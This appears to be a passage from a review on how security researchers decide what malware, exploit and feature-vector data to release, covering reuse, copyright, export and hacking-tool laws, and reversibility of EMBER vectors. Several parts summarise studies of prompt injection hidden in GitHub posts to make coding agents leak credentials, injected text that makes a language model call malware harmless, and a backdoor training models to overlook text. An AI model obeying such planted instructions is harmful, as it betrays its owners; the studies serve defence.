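The researchers also checked whether anyone had reused the data in new work. They looked only at 92 accessible datasets whose papers had at least 20 citations, which should favor the useful ones. Even so, 41% had never been reused, and the median for the rest was two reuses. Tranco, a regularly updated ranking of the million most popular internet domains, accounts for most of the total, with 499 reuses. The next most reused dataset had 42. Researchers hardly ever reused recordings of internet traffic, possibly because traffic changes quickly and free tools make it easy to collect more. Of three collections of program files, one had 11 reuses and another had none.

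These figures weaken the common argument that gating stops other teams from building on the data, because few teams reuse a typical dataset. But the study measured reuse in new research, so it provides little evidence of how many people download a dataset just to check the original result. It also left out datasets that authors offered on request, so it can't show whether requests succeed.

The data end in 2023, two years before USENIX's rule took effect. There is some reason to expect the rule to work. Crowder and colleagues cite a study of the psychology journal *Cognition*, which made data sharing compulsory in 2015. The share of papers with an availability statement then rose by 53 percentage points, and the share with reusable data rose by 40. In *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research*, Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) judge that artifact efforts in security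 have improved availability and quality but have not yet increased reuse. They want researchers to maintain artifacts on shared infrastructure, where other teams can run and extend them.

### Copyright, contracts and privacy

Copyright prevents the release of many files that would not help an attacker, such as the harmless programs missing from EMBER2024. Permission to install a program does not normally include permission to distribute copies. Criminals presumably own the copyright in their malware too, but they are unlikely to enforce it.

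Contracts can have the same effect. VirusTotal supplies samples to paying customers and approved academics, generally on terms that limit sharing. A researcher can publish the files' hashes instead, but readers must then obtain the files themselves. VirusTotal has long limited free accounts to 500 automated lookups a day and reserved downloads for accounts with special access. At that rate, just looking up the 3.2 million files in EMBER2024 would take more than 17 years.

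A dataset that draws on many sources inherits all of their terms. Ampel and Samtani (2026), in *HACKERSIGNAL*, combined 7.45 million documents from 64 sources, including hacker forums, exploit archives and official lists of software flaws. They sorted the sources into four release categories:

- Redistributable: the full text is public. This covers US government lists, which are in the public domain, and Exploit-DB, which has an open license.
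- Research-only: the text is available for research, subject to the source's own terms.
- Pointer: the release omits the text but keeps its hash, length, date, source and any CVE numbers. Many of the forums and scraped websites are in this category.
- Excluded: the source is not in the release.

These categories mostly depend on permission, not danger. Attack code from Exploit-DB is available in full because its license allows that, while ordinary conversation from some forums is missing because the site's terms are unclear or restrictive. Copying Exploit-DB adds little risk, since attackers can already visit it. Still, readers can't tell from a "restricted" label how dangerous a dataset's contents are.

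Forum posts also raise privacy issues. Ampel and Samtani replaced each author's name with a code computed from the name and a secret key. Anyone could match an ordinary hash to a name by hashing a list of known usernames, but matching these codes requires the key. The code also differs from forum to forum, so nobody can use it to link the same person's accounts. It protects authors less when the release includes the post itself, because someone may be able to find the author by searching for the wording. Ampel and Samtani accept takedown requests. They also prohibit attempts to identify forum users and use of the data to train automated exploit models, though nobody can check whether people who have downloaded a public file comply.

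### Export controls

Export laws apply to software and technical information as well as goods, and sending a file to a colleague abroad can count as an export. The relevant rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and most of the European Union. Its members write a common control list into their own laws.

In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement added export control entries on "intrusion software." The term covers software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. The software must also extract or change data, or change a program's normal execution path so that it runs instructions from outside.

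The list controls software specially designed to generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Posting malware samples or a single exploit therefore generally falls outside these entries, and posting hashes or feature vectors certainly does. But the altering programs that Košťál and Jureček ran look a lot like software for generating intrusion software, although a lawyer could argue about whether they were "specially designed" to do that.

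Security researchers complained that the 2013 wording could require a license to report a flaw to a foreign vendor. In 2017 the members exempted the exchange of information needed to respond to an attack, as well as vulnerability disclosure, which means communicating with the people responsible for fixing a flaw. Those exemptions cover technology but not finished tools. The exemption for basic scientific research also covers only technology, and it excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. Research on getting past commercial antivirus products would have trouble qualifying.

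The exemption that helps researchers most is for material "in the public domain," which the list defines as available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. The exemption therefore covers a team that posts its altering program for anyone to download, but not one that gives the program only to approved applicants who promise not to pass it on, even though most security researchers would consider the public release riskier.

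Since 2022, a US license exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports has let people send these items to most countries without applying for a license. It excludes certain governments and countries, and cases where the sender has reason to know that the recipient will use the item on systems without authorization. The owner of a gated dataset that includes such a tool therefore has to know where applicants are and whether they work for a government.

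### Offenses of supplying hacking tools

Many countries also make it a crime to supply tools for breaking into computers. The common model is Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001). It covers programs designed or adapted primarily for committing computer offenses, when the supplier intends someone to use them that way. It expressly excludes authorized testing and the protection of computer systems. National laws differ in what the supplier must have known or intended.

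Section 202c of the German criminal code makes it a crime to prepare certain computer offenses by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. When Germany adopted the provision in 2007, researchers feared that it would outlaw ordinary testing tools. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected three complaints in 2009 but read the provision narrowly. It held that the provision covers a program only if its maker developed or modified it with the aim of committing offenses and that aim is outwardly visible, so it is not enough that criminals could use the program.

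This protects most tools that researchers write for testing, but it helps little with a collection of real malware, because criminals wrote those programs to commit crimes. Anyone who posts them has to argue instead that they were not preparing a crime, which the offense also requires. Under German law, a person who foresees an offense as possible and accepts it can be acting intentionally. Giving live samples to a known laboratory is safer under that test than leaving them on an open website. Hashes and feature vectors are not programs, so this part of the provision does not cover them.

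Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader because it punishes not only anyone who supplies an article intending it to help commit a computer offense, but also anyone who supplies it "believing that it is likely" to be used for one. An article can be any program or data in electronic form, and the maximum penalty is again two years. The section contains no defense for research. The Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, advises its prosecutors to consider whether the article was developed solely for crime and whether it has widespread legitimate uses. This guidance affects who is prosecuted but does not change the offense.

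In principle, then, the British offense could cover a file of feature vectors, though it would be hard to show that the researcher believed a crime was likely to follow. Releasing a finished attack tool is legally riskier, and the risk can grow after publication. If a British researcher had released Hidden Tear, the teaching ransomware, they could have said sincerely on the first day that misuse seemed unlikely. Once criminals had started using it, the researcher could much less easily have said so while still offering the download.

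Vetting applicants helps a researcher under both criminal laws because it is evidence that the researcher expected legitimate use. Under export law, however, vetting can remove the exemption for public material. A team may therefore need legal advice before releasing a dangerous tool only to vetted applicants, but can usually post a spreadsheet of hashes publicly without it.

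## How do researchers decide what to release and what to hold back?

Laws and conference rules settle some cases, but researchers make most release decisions themselves. People who write proof-of-concept exploits have described how they decide what to release, and a few research teams have published their reasons.

### How exploit writers decide

Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues interviewed 16 people who write such exploits and presented the results in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?* at USENIX Security in 2026. They recruited participants through social media, mailing lists, conferences and personal introductions, and accepted only people who had written at least one exploit from start to finish. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two of the researchers independently labeled every transcript by theme, and their labels agreed closely.

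People may exaggerate their hacking skills, so the researchers checked participants' claims where they could. Public records of software flaws credited many of the participants, and some demonstrated an exploit over a shared screen. For participants bound by confidentiality agreements, the researchers could only judge whether the accounts were consistent and technically detailed.

The participants were all men, came from five continents, and were mostly penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Few new themes appeared after the twelfth interview, so the researchers had probably heard most of what this kind of person would tell them. But exploit writers who agree to talk to academics may be more careful than those who don't, and 16 interviews can't show how common any practice is.

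The participants described several ways of reducing the risk:

- They wait. One publishes only after the vendor has released a patch and users have had a few months to install it. Another holds back fully working exploits for a year or two.
- They leave out the code. One tells vendors about a flaw but rarely sends them his exploit, because he has heard of exploits appearing online days after someone sent them to a vendor.
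- They report to a national coordination center instead of the public.
- They weaken the demonstration. One made a database pause instead of crashing it, which was enough to prove the flaw.
- They keep the code on their own machines under strict security.

Six of the 16 participants had never published an exploit, including one who said he had written 2,000. Precautions don't always work. One participant said an exploit he had helped write "ended up in the wrong hands" and affected several organizations, after which he distanced himself from the work. He also pointed out that a patch does not protect everyone immediately.

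The study takes its title from a participant who compared an exploit to a knife, which can feed a family or kill somebody, depending on who holds it. Al Alsadi and colleagues interpret this as shifting responsibility onto the user. The comparison is partly fair, but whoever writes an exploit still chooses whom to give it to.

### Why "responsible" and "irresponsible" are poor labels

Al Alsadi and colleagues reject the division that security people often make between responsible and irresponsible disclosure, partly because the same person may behave differently from one case to the next. One participant reported a flaw to Microsoft, got no useful response and posted his script online. He said a patch arrived through Windows Update three days later. Another tried to report flaws in smart lights, and the manufacturer told him to go away. He usually takes a friendly tone with vendors and avoids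 setting deadlines in his first message, since he thinks threats are more likely to bring in lawyers.

The participant who posted the Microsoft script had also sold exploits, and once kept a Facebook flaw to himself for about two months because it was useful to him. He now says he prefers to report flaws, so it would be hard to put him in either category.

Participants also meant very different things by "exploit". For some, code that crashes a program is enough, while one described his ideal as typing in an address and getting complete control of the machine. Publishing code that only causes a crash is much less dangerous than publishing a tool that takes over a machine, even if both follow the same disclosure procedure.

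Al Alsadi and colleagues go further and call the vendor's responsiveness the main influence on disclosure decisions. Sixteen interviews can't establish that ranking, and Microsoft may already have been working on the patch when the script appeared. Their criticism of the two labels is more convincing, but it doesn't make every choice equally defensible, since keeping a flaw secret to exploit it is irresponsible by any standard.

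### Most papers give no reasons

Academic researchers mostly don't explain their release decisions well, even though they have to write their papers up for reviewers. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Of these papers, 57% acknowledged that the work could be misused, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse.

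Happe and Cito found that researchers published their code for 21 of the 54 papers and printed the attack prompts without the full code in another six. In four papers, the researchers said they were withholding or gating the code for security reasons, and in the remaining 23 they said nothing about availability. Happe and Cito also found that 91% of the papers described precautions such as isolating the test machines, which protect the experiment but not the public. The researchers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and made a decision on that basis in only four papers.

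The pattern extends beyond AI agents. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) covers all 1,154 papers from top security venues in 2024 and reports a lack of discussion of how to balance harms and benefits. The 24 researchers interviewed for the study strongly wanted to act ethically but considered different values and reached inconsistent decisions.

The teams discussed below did give reasons, which already makes them better than average. Their reasons mostly come down to five questions.

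### Has anyone fixed the flaw?

Gmail uses a program called Magika to identify each attachment's type, so that it can send PDFs to a PDF malware scanner, for example. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind found that they could fool Magika 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file. Gmail would then send the file to the wrong scanner, which was more likely to miss the malware.

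The researchers had permission from the Gmail team and worked with Google's engineers to add a defense to Gmail before publishing. With the defense in place, even an attacker with a lot of computing power would have to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The researchers released the defense code but withheld the attack code so that criminals could not use it in real malware campaigns. They invited universities to request the attack code.

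Google has fixed the flaw, but only in Gmail. Magika is open source, and anyone who runs the original version without a similar defense is presumably still exposed. Withholding the attack code may help protect them, even though the researchers say they built it from published methods.

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that has no complete fix. Security companies increasingly use language models to summarize suspicious files for human analysts. The researchers added text to malicious programs to present them as legitimate security tools. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally recognized 35 test files as malicious, but it called 30 of them harmless once the text was added. When the researchers instructed the model to distrust such claims, it still called 15 of the 35 harmless.

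Choi and colleagues released no attack code, no samples and no program for generating the text, and kept their description of the text abstract. That is a reasonable response to an unfixed flaw. But it probably won't hold back skilled attackers for long, because the paper explains the principles behind the text, and writing prose takes less specialized skill than writing an exploit.

A fix also has to reach the people who need it. Google could protect every Gmail user at once by changing its own servers, but people have to update software they install themselves. In Cyentia's data, owners had fixed only about 70% of affected systems after a year, so it is reasonable for the exploit writer to wait a year or two.

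### Is the material already public?

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, made the most open release of the group. They searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub for text that the website doesn't display but that AI agents read. They found many harmless uses and 43 attacks, in which someone had hidden instructions meant to make another person's agent act against its owner, in some cases by handing over passwords or access keys.

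The researchers released the attacks as they found them, except that they removed usernames and replaced any real credentials. They included a warning never to show the attacks to an agent that can take actions. They released the text mainly because developers need it to test their agents against real attacks. The attacks were also already public, and 34 of the 43 were still online when the researchers checked again in November 2026.

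These attacks were already public, but they were scattered among millions of ordinary posts. Nakibly and Babo collected them in one place, which helps attackers as well as defenders. The help to attackers is probably slight. When the researchers tried the attacks on five language models, four never followed the hidden instructions, and the fifth followed them in eight of the 43 cases. None of the attacks worked once the researchers removed the hidden text, so defenders have a simple remedy, although it also removes instructions that projects have hidden for their own agents.

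A dataset of decompiled malware is a simpler case because nearly all of the malware was already public. A decompiler reconstructs something close to a finished program's source code. In *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, Efe and Raina (2026) used two decompilers on 50 malicious and 50 harmless programs to test whether language models could tell them apart. They then released the reconstructed code. Of the malicious programs, 49 came from theZoo, a public malware collection. The other was a simple keystroke recorder based on a technique that others had described long before.

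Efe and Raina judged that the marginal risk was small and that the benefit to reproducibility outweighed it. Their judgment seems sound, since anyone who wants to misuse these programs can download the originals from theZoo, and the originals are more useful than an imperfect reconstruction.

### Does it work as it stands?

Some teams publish a dangerous method but restrict access to what it produces. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes an attack that secretly trains language models to overlook certain text. The training method is public, as are the programs that generate the training data, tools for detecting the attack and a record of every result. Only researchers can get the trained models, and each request needs separate approval, because the models are "directly usable artifacts."

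The researchers say the attack takes little more than one idea and access to a service for retraining models. Their gate therefore can't stop a competent attacker, though it does stop people who would use a ready-made model but wouldn't bother to train one. It is only a minor inconvenience for other researchers.

Researchers can also remove the dangerous parts before release. In *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to its opponents' defenses, the researchers withheld their attack program but were preparing a reduced version for release. The reduced version omits the code that encrypts the malicious payload, disguises its name and contacts the attacker's server. They describe these parts as "structurally absent rather than switched off," so nobody can restore them by changing a setting.

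Leaving parts out of the *Whetstones* program is a sounder precaution than the deliberate flaw in Hidden Tear, a piece of ransomware written for teaching. Anyone who downloads the reduced program would have to write the missing parts themselves, and many criminals, though not all, lack the skill to do so.

Researchers can also release harmless substitutes for dangerous material. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies AI coding agents that save code and reuse it later, which means malicious code can stay in an agent's collection. The researchers released "safe test stubs" that imitate each type of malware but can't do what real malware does. Other people can use the stubs to test the paper's main claim, that agents save and run code they shouldn't, but not to find out how much damage real malware would do.

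### Does a reader need it to check the claim?

Withholding a file does little harm if nobody needs it to check the result. For *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers built fake applications to lure AI attackers away from real ones. They plan to release the tasks, the programs that score them and the results of individual runs. They will withhold their reference exploits and the AI attackers' full transcripts and command logs, because these contain working attacks.

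With that release, readers will be able to recalculate the figures for two of the experiments from individual runs, but for another they will get only totals. They won't be able to judge whether the researchers scored a particular attack correctly, because that requires the transcript. A log of a successful attack contains the instructions for repeating it, but logs are easy to overlook in a release decision because they seem like mere records.

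Mellafe (2026) divided his material in a similar way in *The Coverage Gap*. Chile has designated 915 organizations, including banks, hospitals and power companies, as vitally important. Mellafe checked whether each one's website had a standard file listing a contact for reporting security flaws. Only 16 (1.7%) did. He released the results and a tool that matches the organizations to their internet domains, so anyone can reproduce that figure.

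Mellafe is withholding the weaknesses he found at individual organizations until they have had time to fix them, because attackers could use the list to choose targets. He says the released material is enough to reproduce the study's overall claims, but that is an overstatement, because the evidence for his estimate that 23.5% of the organizations run outdated or vulnerable software is in the part he withheld. Splitting a dataset like this works well, but authors should say which results readers cannot check with the released part.

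Sometimes even a full release wouldn't let anyone repeat the experiment. Choi and colleagues tested commercial language models that their owners can change at any time, and they acknowledge that this limits reproducibility. A reader with all the altered files might still get different answers from Gemini. Keeping the files private therefore hurt reproducibility less than it would have if the models had been downloadable.

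### Who would be hit?

The victims of a misused release are usually not the researchers or the vendor, and they may be unable to protect themselves. Mellafe's list is the clearest example, because hospitals and water companies tend to fix security problems slowly and their customers can't easily switch to another supplier. But he collected everything from public sources without breaking into anything, and the tool he released makes it easier for others to do the same. Withholding the list therefore only makes attackers do the work of compiling it themselves, though that can be enough to make a lazy attacker choose another target.

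Releasing data can also harm the people in it. Al Alsadi and colleagues did not share their interview transcripts, even with names removed, because many of the participants are well known and the technical details could identify them. The researchers released the interview questions and an excerpt from their list of themes. Others can use these to run a similar study, but they can't check how the researchers interpreted what the 16 participants said.

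Potential harm to victims is a weaker reason to withhold an attack when few people depend on the system it targets. Publishing a way around an academic detector that no company uses does almost no immediate harm, but the same method may work on commercial products. Researchers can test for that before deciding what to release.

### Decisions for the altered-malware study

Applying the five questions to the six artifacts from Košťál and Jureček's attack on the EMBER detector gives these decisions:

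| Artifact | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with hashes | Publish | A hash can't run, and readers need the list to find the same files |
| Feature vectors | Publish | They can't run either, and readers need them to recompute the detector's scores |
| Altered files | Give to antivirus companies and vetted researchers first, and to everyone some months later | Some may still work, and weaker antivirus products may miss them |
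| Altering program | Give to vetted researchers only | It works as it stands, and no single update to a detector stops it |
| Weights of the attacked detector | Publish | EMBER is a research model, and its makers have already released it |
| Harmless files | Publish hashes only | Other companies own the copyright |

Few people would object to publishing the hashes. The case for publishing the feature vectors and weights is nearly as strong, but only because EMBER is an academic model. If the researchers had attacked a commercial antivirus product, access to the vectors and weights would need to be gated at least, since criminals could use them to practice evading that product.

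People could reasonably disagree about releasing the altered malware files. Košťál and Jureček published theirs for anyone to download. In their favor, the original malware came from a public collection, and most of the leading antivirus products held up well against the altered versions. Old malware is also less useful to a new criminal than it might seem, because much of it connects to a server that someone else controlled.

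The argument for waiting is that the altered files may still work, which the researchers didn't test. If they do, people with weaker antivirus products are at risk, and they had no say in the decision. A few months' delay would let antivirus companies add signatures, and other researchers could still apply for the files in the meantime. Waiting probably reduces the risk only slightly, so someone who cares a lot about open data could defend publishing at once.

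The altering program is the hardest case. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) built such a program for Android apps in *DroidBreaker*, and it roughly halved the number of detections on VirusTotal. They released the code, so they evidently disagree with the decision in the table. Defenders can use such a program to produce new training examples whenever they need them, while a fixed set of altered files goes out of date.

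Defenders can get that benefit through gated access, while an open release would also save criminals a lot of work. The makers could also publish a reduced version, as in *Whetstones*, and offer the complete one only to applicants, as far as export controls allow. If they have already posted the program publicly, restricting access to someone else's copy achieves nothing.

### Does withholding protect vendors or weak papers?

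Critics say withholding protects vendors from embarrassment, so they have less reason to fix their products. The participant who got his Microsoft patch three days after posting his script would probably agree. Critics also object that withholding lets researchers choose who gets access. The Magika researchers worked for the company whose product they attacked, and they decided who could ask for the attack code. Their invitation mentions only universities, which leaves out independent testers and competing companies.

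But researchers can disclose a flaw without releasing attack code. The Magika researchers published the flaw, the attack's success rate and the code for the defense, which outsiders can test with their own attacks. If a vendor ignores a report, a researcher can announce the flaw and describe its effects without supplying a working exploit. Cyentia's figures also don't show that companies patch faster when exploit code comes out before the patch, and the one Microsoft example doesn't outweigh those figures.

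The complaint about weak papers has better evidence. Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier methods for disguising malicious Android apps and found that many of the altered apps didn't work properly. The original researchers had often missed this because they tested only whether an app would install and start, so they overestimated how well their attacks worked.

Only five of the ten teams had published their attack code. For four of the other five methods, Scano and colleagues couldn't verify whether the altered apps could reliably be built. Withholding the code had protected those claims from scrutiny, intentionally or not. It may also have made the attacks look more dangerous than they were, which would seem to justify withholding the code.

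None of the ten teams had published the code for testing whether an altered app still worked. That code would have been the most useful artifact for checking their claims, and it is much less dangerous than the attack, since a criminal can run the malware to see if it works. A team that wants to keep its attack private should publish its tests and the result for each file, and let a conference committee or vetted researchers run the rest. If it won't do this, readers have good reason to doubt its reported success rate.

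## Can feature vectors and disabled samples be turned back into working malware?

The case for publishing feature vectors was that they can't run, but it also matters whether somebody could reconstruct the program from them. Disabled samples are a more direct worry, because somebody might undo the change that stops them from running.

Almost certainly no one can rebuild working malware from the feature vectors in common use. Someone with the right skills can restore a disarmed sample, though there are easier ways to get malware. In both cases, the quickest way to get the original file is usually to find it using the hash that researchers publish with each item.

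### What a feature vector keeps

A feature extractor is a function that takes a file and always returns the same vector for that file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write this function as φ: Z → X, where Z is the set of all possible files and X is the set of vectors. Recovering a file from its vector means running φ backward, which nobody can do reliably if many files share a vector.

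Joyce and colleagues compute the 2,568 numbers in each EMBER2024 vector from the feature groups in the table. Many of these groups depend on a Windows program's header, the block near the start of the file that Windows uses to load the rest.

| Feature group | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| General information | File size, overall randomness, first four bytes | Everything after the fourth byte |
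| Byte histogram | How often each of the 256 byte values occurs | The order of the bytes |
| Byte-entropy histogram | Which byte values occur in orderly stretches and which in random-looking ones | Where those stretches are |
| Strings | Number and average length of readable strings, and counts for 76 telltale strings or patterns | The text itself |
| Header fields | Dates, sizes, version numbers and loading settings | The code that the settings apply to |
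| Sections | Name, size and randomness of each part of the program | The contents of each part |
| Imports and exports | Functions that the program borrows from Windows or offers to other programs | When, why and with what data it calls them |
| Data directories | Size and location of items such as icons and debugging data | The items |
| Rich header | Traces of the tools that built the program | The source code |
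| Digital signature | Number of certificates, their dates, whether the signer vouched for itself | Who signed it |
| Parsing warnings | Which of 88 tracked problems came up when reading the file | The faulty bytes |

No row includes the program's instructions in order, and malware needs those to work. Detectors perform surprisingly well without them. For Linux programs, Android apps and PDFs, the extractor can fill only the first four rows, a total of 696 numbers. Joyce and colleagues trained detectors separately for each of these file types, and they scored between 0.9868 and 0.9933 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

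*Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) reports that the 2018 version of the EMBER vector had 2,381 numbers, including 1,280 for imports and 256 for each of the two histograms. Windows has far more than 1,280 functions, so EMBER hashes each function name into one of a fixed number of slots, and unrelated functions can end up in the same slot.

### How many files share a vector

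The byte histogram is the easiest group to analyze. Suppose a file is four bytes long and the histogram shows that one value occurs twice and two others once each. If the bytes are A, A, B and C, the file could be AABC, ABCA, CABA or one of several others. The number of possible orderings is

4! / (2! × 1! × 1!) = 24 / 2 = 12

A file of n bytes in which the 256 possible values occur c₀, c₁, …, c₂₅₅ times has n! / (c₀! × c₁! × … × c₂₅₅!) orderings. For a 1,024-byte file in which every value occurs four times, that is 1,024! / (4!)²⁵⁶, or about 2 to the power 7,595. There are 2 to the power 8,192 possible files of that length, so the histogram rules out nearly all of them but still leaves far more than any computer could try. An even spread of values gives the most orderings for a given length. Real programs are less even, with long runs of zeros, but they are also much longer than a kilobyte.

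The other groups narrow the choice, but not nearly to a single file. At four bytes per number, a vector takes up about 10 kilobytes, while the made-up program that Joyce and colleagues use as an example takes up 8.8 megabytes. There are far fewer possible vectors than possible files of that size, so enormous numbers of files must share a vector.

A weakness of this argument is that nearly all of those files are gibberish. The letters of a short sentence also have a huge number of orderings, but people can solve anagrams because so few of the orderings make sense. An attacker would be satisfied with any working program that matched the vector, however many broken ones also matched.

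The main obstacle is finding a working program. A program whose bytes are in nearly the right order usually crashes, so the searcher learns very little from each failed attempt, whereas someone solving an anagram can recognize a near miss and improve on it.

### The inverse feature-mapping problem

Researchers call the difficulty of turning a vector back into a file the inverse feature-mapping problem. They usually encounter it when trying to fool a detector. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an attacker who has a malicious program with the vector x and finds a change δ that would make the detector classify x + δ as harmless. The attacker then needs a program whose vector is x + δ, which may be impossible to make. Some vectors match no file, such as one describing a ten-byte program that imports fifty functions.

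Editing a program also changes more than the attacker intends. Suppose the plan is to add one Windows function to the imports and leave everything else alone. The new call needs valid parameters and perhaps another library, and these additions make the file longer and alter its byte counts. The edited program therefore has the vector

x + δ + η

where η is the combined effect of what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Attackers generally can't calculate η in advance, and it can push the detector's score in either direction.

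Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a disguised program can exist only if some allowable δ fools the detector, and that one must exist if the attacker also has edits that can produce every allowable δ exactly. Images generally meet this second condition, because an attacker can change each pixel separately, but programs generally don't. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended version under the same title.

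Someone who has only a published vector is much worse off than an attacker who starts with a working program and needs to change it slightly, which lowers the risk of releasing a dataset of vectors.

The difficulty of inverting φ does little to protect a detector, because an attacker who already has malware can edit it directly and check the result. Pierazzi and colleagues did this with Android malware, taking a few minutes per app on average. The modified apps evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it. They shared the code with other researchers through a private repository, which is a form of gated access.

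An approximate inverse can also be good enough. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier attacks that translated feature changes into file changes only roughly. The resulting files still evaded antivirus scanners, even though their feature vectors didn't match the intended ones.

*Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on three systems that are used to determine whether two pieces of program code came from the same source code. Although the feature extraction in these systems isn't reversible, the best attack got a piece of code matched to a chosen, unrelated piece in 36.6% to 83.43% of attempts, depending on the system.

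### Features that researchers have tried to reverse

There is no well-known attempt to rebuild programs from EMBER vectors. The closest evidence comes from experiments on domain names and ordinary text, which are much shorter than programs and should be easier to recover.

Some malware finds the server that controls it by looking up hundreds of random-looking domain names, most of which don't exist. A detector called FANCI spots infected computers from these failed lookups. To train it, an organization also needs harmless failed lookups, such as those caused by typing errors, and these can reveal what people on its network were doing. Holmes, Drichel and Meyer (2021) asked in *Sharing FANCI Features* whether organizations could safely share the feature vectors instead of the names.

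FANCI turns each name into 45 numbers, such as its length and the proportion of digits. Holmes and colleagues estimated that there are about 10⁴⁰² possible names and 10⁶⁵ possible vectors, an average of roughly 10³³⁷ names per vector. But combining features narrows the possibilities further. For example, one feature is the number of different characters, and another is that number divided by the length of the main part of the name. If these are 8 and 0.8, the main part has 10 characters, and if 30% of those are digits, it has three digits. Holmes and colleagues made as many of these deductions as they could and still had far too many possible names.

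They then trained a neural network to guess names from vectors, using about 362,000 real names from each of three academic networks in Germany and the Czech Republic. They scored each guess by the number of single-character corrections it needed, divided by the length of the guess or the real name, whichever was longer, so 0 is a perfect guess. When they tested a model on data from the same network, most of which was in its training data, the average score was 0.46 to 0.53, meaning about half the characters were wrong. On another network's data, it was 0.61 to 0.75.

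Many of the real names also shared vectors. Each set of 362,000 names produced only about 170,000 to 288,000 different vectors, and no model can distinguish two names with the same vector.

The best guesses are more worrying than the average. The top tenth of guesses on other networks' data scored an average of 0.276, and about half of these were reverse lookups, in which the name is a numerical internet address written in a fixed format. Holmes and colleagues argue that these names aren't sensitive and that sharing the features is therefore low-risk. They are probably right about reverse lookups, but a dataset whose sensitive items had a regular format would be less safe. Their neural network also had only about 300,000 weights, and a larger one might do somewhat better.

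An outsider can also attack such data by testing guesses. FANCI's extractor is public, so an outsider can compute the vectors for a list of likely names and look for matches. Holmes and colleagues point out that a table of every possible name would be impossibly large, but a list of plausible ones wouldn't be. Malware vectors are less exposed to this attack because an outsider must already have the file to test a guess.

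Reversing works much better on embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes from text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) points out that these vectors aren't unique to one text either. Elaasar and Lopes still recovered a good deal of text from two commercial embedding services and one free model (*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, 2026). They used passages of 60 to 80 characters and counted a result as exact if it matched the original apart from capital letters and surrounding spaces.

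| Type of text | Exact matches, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Exact matches, Mistral's mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Elaasar and Lopes also cite a 2023 study whose strongest attack exactly recovered 92% of its 32-token texts. A token is a word or part of one. The two studies used different data and settings, so the gap between their results doesn't mean that newer embeddings are safer.

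The most important difference from EMBER is probably the size of the vector relative to its input. OpenAI's embedding uses 1,536 numbers for about 70 characters of text, which is many times more space than the text needs. EMBER2024 uses 2,568 numbers for a file of up to 100 megabytes. Short English prompts are also fairly predictable, so a language model can fill gaps with likely words. The health prompts may have been the easiest to reconstruct because so many used stock phrases, though Elaasar and Lopes didn't test that explanation.

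The low figures for program code are reassuring, since the attack failed more than 90% of the time even on pieces of one or two lines. Partial success is also worth less with code, because one wrong byte can stop a program from running, while a reader can still understand a sentence with one wrong word.

EMBER vectors are hard to reverse because they leave out most of the file, not because the extraction method is secret. All the reconstruction attacks that *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) surveys need either access to the embedding model or a leaked set of texts with their vectors. EMBER's extraction code is public, so anyone with a collection of programs can make as many pairs of programs and vectors as they like.

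A team that publishes neural-network embeddings of malware therefore shouldn't assume they are as safe as EMBER's counts. The risk is greatest for short malicious scripts, some only a few lines long. Before release, the team could train a model to reconstruct samples from the embeddings and measure how much it recovers.

### What attackers can get without reversing anything

Feature datasets can still help attackers, mainly through the hashes. EMBER2024 leaves out the malware itself but lists several hashes for every file, and Joyce and colleagues provide a program that uses them to download the original files from VirusTotal. The program requires a VirusTotal key, according to its documentation on Rust Digger's *VTPipeline* page, so VirusTotal decides who can get the malware this way.

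When a dataset provides only a file's hash, access to the file depends on the least restrictive collection that holds it. Joyce and colleagues describe VirusShare as the largest public malware collection they know of, with 41.7 million files available for download. VirusTotal's restrictions hardly matter for a file that is also on VirusShare, but they matter a lot if VirusTotal has the only copy.

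People who can download from these collections can find plenty of malware without EMBER2024, so the hashes add little risk. The labels add slightly more because they make it easier to choose which malware to download. They give the software flaw exploited by 2,991 files and the group thought to be behind 16,170. They also mark the files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first, though at least five products detected each one in a later scan.

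Names and strings also provide information. The EMBER2024 download contains raw features, which users convert into vectors themselves. Joyce and colleagues list download sizes that total about 48 gigabytes, or some 15 kilobytes per file. A vector represents an imported function as a number in a slot that other functions may share, whereas the raw record gives the function's name in plain text, along with the names of the program's sections and the date in the program's header.

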